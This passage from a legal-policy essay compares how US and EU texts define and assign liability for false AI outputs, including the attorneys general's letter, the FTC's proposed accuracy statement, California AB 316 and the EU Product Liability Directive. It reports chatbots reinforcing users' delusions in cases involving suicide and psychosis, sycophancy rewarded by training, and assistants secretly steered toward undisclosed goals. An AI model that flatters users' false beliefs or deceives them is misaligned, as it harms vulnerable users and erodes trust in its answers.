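Under that definition, a wrong birthday is a delusional output, but the letter's examples come from cases of suicide, violence and psychosis. In several of these cases, a chatbot had encouraged a user's delusions or assured them that they were sane. AppleInsider's *Attorneys general urge Apple and other tech giants to curb harmful AI* defined delusional responses more narrowly, as false or misleading answers designed to reinforce what the user already believes, and distinguished them from hallucinations.

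The narrower meaning fits the examples better, but a company's lawyers would look to the footnote. The definition affects how much work the attorneys general are asking for when they want companies to log incidents publicly, publish timelines for responding, and notify users exposed to potentially harmful delusional outputs. A company could do this for conversations that feed a user's delusions, but doing it for every false statement that might harm someone would be a far larger task, and would arguably include telling patients that the accusation against Dr. Holt was false.

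Human-like wording evidently doesn't stop officials from pursuing a company once they have decided to. The attorneys general often use such wording, describing bots "attacking the self-esteem" of children and outputs that "sought to substantiate" the AI's own existence. But they also write that after a product's release "the onus falls on the company" to monitor it and correct harmful outputs. They blame a training choice, the heavy use of human feedback, for rewarding answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. Their demands include recalls, independent audits, named executives responsible for safety, and a separation between decisions about revenue and decisions about safety.

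Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such joint letters have no legal force. The attorneys general would have to rely on existing state laws, which require companies to warn users of risks and protect children's privacy online, and forbid them to sell defective products or deceive consumers. A court applying those laws would use their definitions, not the one in the footnote.

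### "Truthful" and "deceptive" in US federal policy

In July 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when asked for facts and ideologically neutral. The order binds developers only through the contracts they sign with agencies.

A second order, in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in FTC, 2026). "Truthful" here describes what a model would generate without state interference. The phrase presupposes that this output is true, but it is often false, as in Dr. Holt's case.

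The FTC responded in July 2026 by proposing the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and took comments until July 31. The proposal concerns section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Its theory is that people expect an AI system to give the best or most accurate answer it can, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system toward some other goal.

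Hallucinations fall outside this theory. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC thinks that false outputs caused by technological limits do not by themselves break the law, but misstating how likely or frequent they are may. If the assistant in Dr. Holt's case had no information and made up the suspension, that would not be deceptive in itself. If the website's owner had advertised that the assistant almost never hallucinates, the advertisement might be deceptive. If the owner had secretly instructed the assistant to steer patients toward clinics that paid for placement, that would be close to the FTC's main concern.

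The FTC's proposal is unusual because it uses "hallucination" to limit what a company must answer for. Whether a false output falls under that limit depends on whether it came from a limitation of the technology or from a design choice that users know nothing about, but these causes are harder to separate than the proposal suggests. Kalai and colleagues found that models guess partly because developers reward guessing, and Liang and colleagues found that training a model to please customers made it less responsive to the facts. A false output from such a model has both causes. The FTC's focus on intentional steering would probably exclude most of these outputs, but the case would be difficult if a developer knowingly traded accuracy for user satisfaction.

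In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the EFF* (2026), three American advocacy groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that no unaltered, truthful version of a model exists for a state law to distort, because a model is not much use after its first stage of training and every later stage involves choices about which answers to prefer. They accept that individual facts in an output can be right or wrong, and that accuracy is a clear idea for a system that reads medical scans, but they call accuracy incoherent as an idea for a language model as a whole.

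That is slightly overstated, because researchers measure how often a model answers factual questions correctly. But it is a strong objection to a standard based on the "best output", since people disagree about the best answer to many questions.

The groups argue that the First Amendment does not allow a federal agency to decide which outputs are accurate enough. They compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers with an undisclosed ideology to change their editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They also object that the FTC has taken a side, because its examples of suppressing accuracy include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'". The groups warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

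The two sides agree on part of the FTC's authority. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the agency may act against false marketing claims and against specific false statements that cause commercial injury. A company that advertised a false hallucination rate would be making a false marketing claim. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency's earlier work on AI largely concerned such claims about what products could do.

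The proposal singles out Colorado's AI law, which prohibited "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that could lead to decisions disfavoring certain people. The FTC argues that section 5 overrides such a law where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the law, but the argument could still affect similar laws elsewhere. Following a state law would not excuse a company for steering its system without telling users.

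If the FTC adopts the statement, it will show how the agency intends to enforce section 5. Companies that market AI systems would have good reason to follow it, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises developers and deployers to record where their systems put other goals ahead of accuracy. Courts would not have to accept the FTC's view that section 5 overrides state law. Dr. Holt would gain nothing directly, because private individuals can't sue under section 5.

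### Laws that assign liability whatever the word

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. This is the excuse that critics of the word "hallucination" fear most. Under this law, Air Canada could not have defended itself by treating its chatbot as responsible for its own actions.

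The statute covers the developer, the deployer and the user but doesn't make any of them liable. Dr. Holt would still have to prove every part of a libel or negligence claim. Defendants keep their other defenses and may present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

Courts will have to separate the forbidden argument from the permitted ones. A company cannot argue that the model did it by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed that the model might do this, because that argument concerns foreseeability. A skilled lawyer can turn the first argument into the second, but the second requires evidence about what the company tested, which a claimant would want to see. Under the statute, OpenAI could also still argue that no employee knew of the accusation against Walters. That argument denies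 actual malice, which the US Constitution requires in a public figure's libel claim, and a state cannot abolish that requirement.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for the harms it covers. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company that puts its own name on another firm's product also counts as a manufacturer, so both the website's owner and the developer could be liable. Member states must apply the directive to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

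The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. DeepSeek's argument in Italy would fail that test, because a problem that every developer knows about has already been discovered. The argument might still influence a court's view of how much safety people are entitled to expect from a chatbot.

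Dr. Holt would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used only for professional purposes. Under its preamble, purely economic loss and privacy violations do not trigger liability by themselves. Losing patients is an economic loss, and damage to reputation is not on the list. Dr. Holt could claim only if the accusation had caused something like a diagnosed depressive illness.

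Even then, the company could argue that the harm came from information, which the preamble says is not a product. The EU's highest court had reasoned similarly in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper. A health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose resembles the column because its words cause the harm. But the chatbot is also software, and its design caused it to produce those words. Courts will have to decide whether to treat such harm as the result of information or of defective software, and their decision could affect injured patients more than the choice of a word for false outputs.

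### The texts compared

| Text and status | Word used | Definition | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide, voluntary | Confabulation | "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" | None, only suggested actions | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy | None | Reach an appropriate level and declare it | Providers of high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | "Hallucinate" | None | Consider the tendency when assessing large-scale risks | Developers of the most capable models that sign |
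| GDPR, Article 5, in force | Accurate | None | Take every reasonable step to correct or erase false personal data | Controllers |
| Texas settlement, five years from 2024 | Hallucination | Output that is "incorrect or misleading" | Explain advertised rates or have them audited | Pieces |
| Italian DeepSeek decision, binding since 2025 | Hallucinations | Output with inaccurate, misleading or invented information | Warn users and work to reduce errors | DeepSeek |
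| Attorneys general's letter, no legal force | Delusional output | False or likely to mislead, including anthropomorphic output | Adopt the requested safeguards | The 13 companies, if existing law supports the demands |
| FTC statement, proposed in July 2026 | Accuracy, deceptive | Steering toward an undisclosed goal counts as deceptive | Disclose the steering or stop it | Companies that market AI systems |
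| California AB 316, in force | Autonomously | None | Do not blame the AI's autonomy | Anyone sued for developing, modifying or using the AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive, from December 9, 2026 | Defective | Lacking the safety people are entitled to expect | Compensate for listed kinds of harm | Manufacturers and some other suppliers |

The word a text uses is not enough to tell a reader who has to do what. NIST, Texas and Italy define two different words in nearly the same way, yet NIST's text imposes no duty, Texas's regulates advertising and Italy's requires warnings. "Accuracy", by contrast, is one word with several meanings. In the AI Act it is a level of performance that a company declares, in the GDPR it is a property of data about a person, and for the FTC it is what a company suppresses when it secretly steers a model.

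### What shaped the wording

NIST's guide contains the clearest record of the public argument over words reaching an official text. In a footnote, NIST reports that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because those words attribute human characteristics to machines, a tendency NIST treats as a risk in its own right. The footnote does not give this objection as the reason NIST chose "confabulation", and the objection applies to that word too. NIST had already used "confabulation" in the draft it published for comment in April 2024, so responses to that draft can't explain the choice, although earlier consultations might.

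The attorneys general drew on journalism and research for their letter. Their footnotes cite a New York Times article about chatbots and "delusional spirals", research on sycophancy, and OpenAI's own account of a model that had become too flattering. The word "delusional" probably came from such coverage, but they don't explain why they chose it.

The December 2025 order required the FTC's proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF trace that order back to the one on "woke AI", whose stated targets include "critical race theory" and "unconscious bias". A public dispute about ideology shaped the proposal, while the question of whether chatbots hallucinate or lie played little part.

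The other texts show at most a resemblance to earlier cases or proposals. AB 316 rules out the argument that made the Air Canada case famous, but doesn't mention the case. The July 2025 federal order's demand for "truthful" models resembles the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021, but the order doesn't cite them, and it pairs truthfulness with a ban on favoring certain ideas, which was not their aim. The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive don't mention the debate over the four words. None of these texts appears to draw on the arguments for "lying" or "bullshit", or on the duty to tell the truth that Wachter and colleagues developed from the argument for "bullshit".

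Similar wording is weak evidence that one text influenced another. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 defined inaccurate data as data that is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and the Texas settlement used "incorrect or misleading" for a hallucination 26 years later. Most likely, lawyers in both places used the ordinary words for a false statement.
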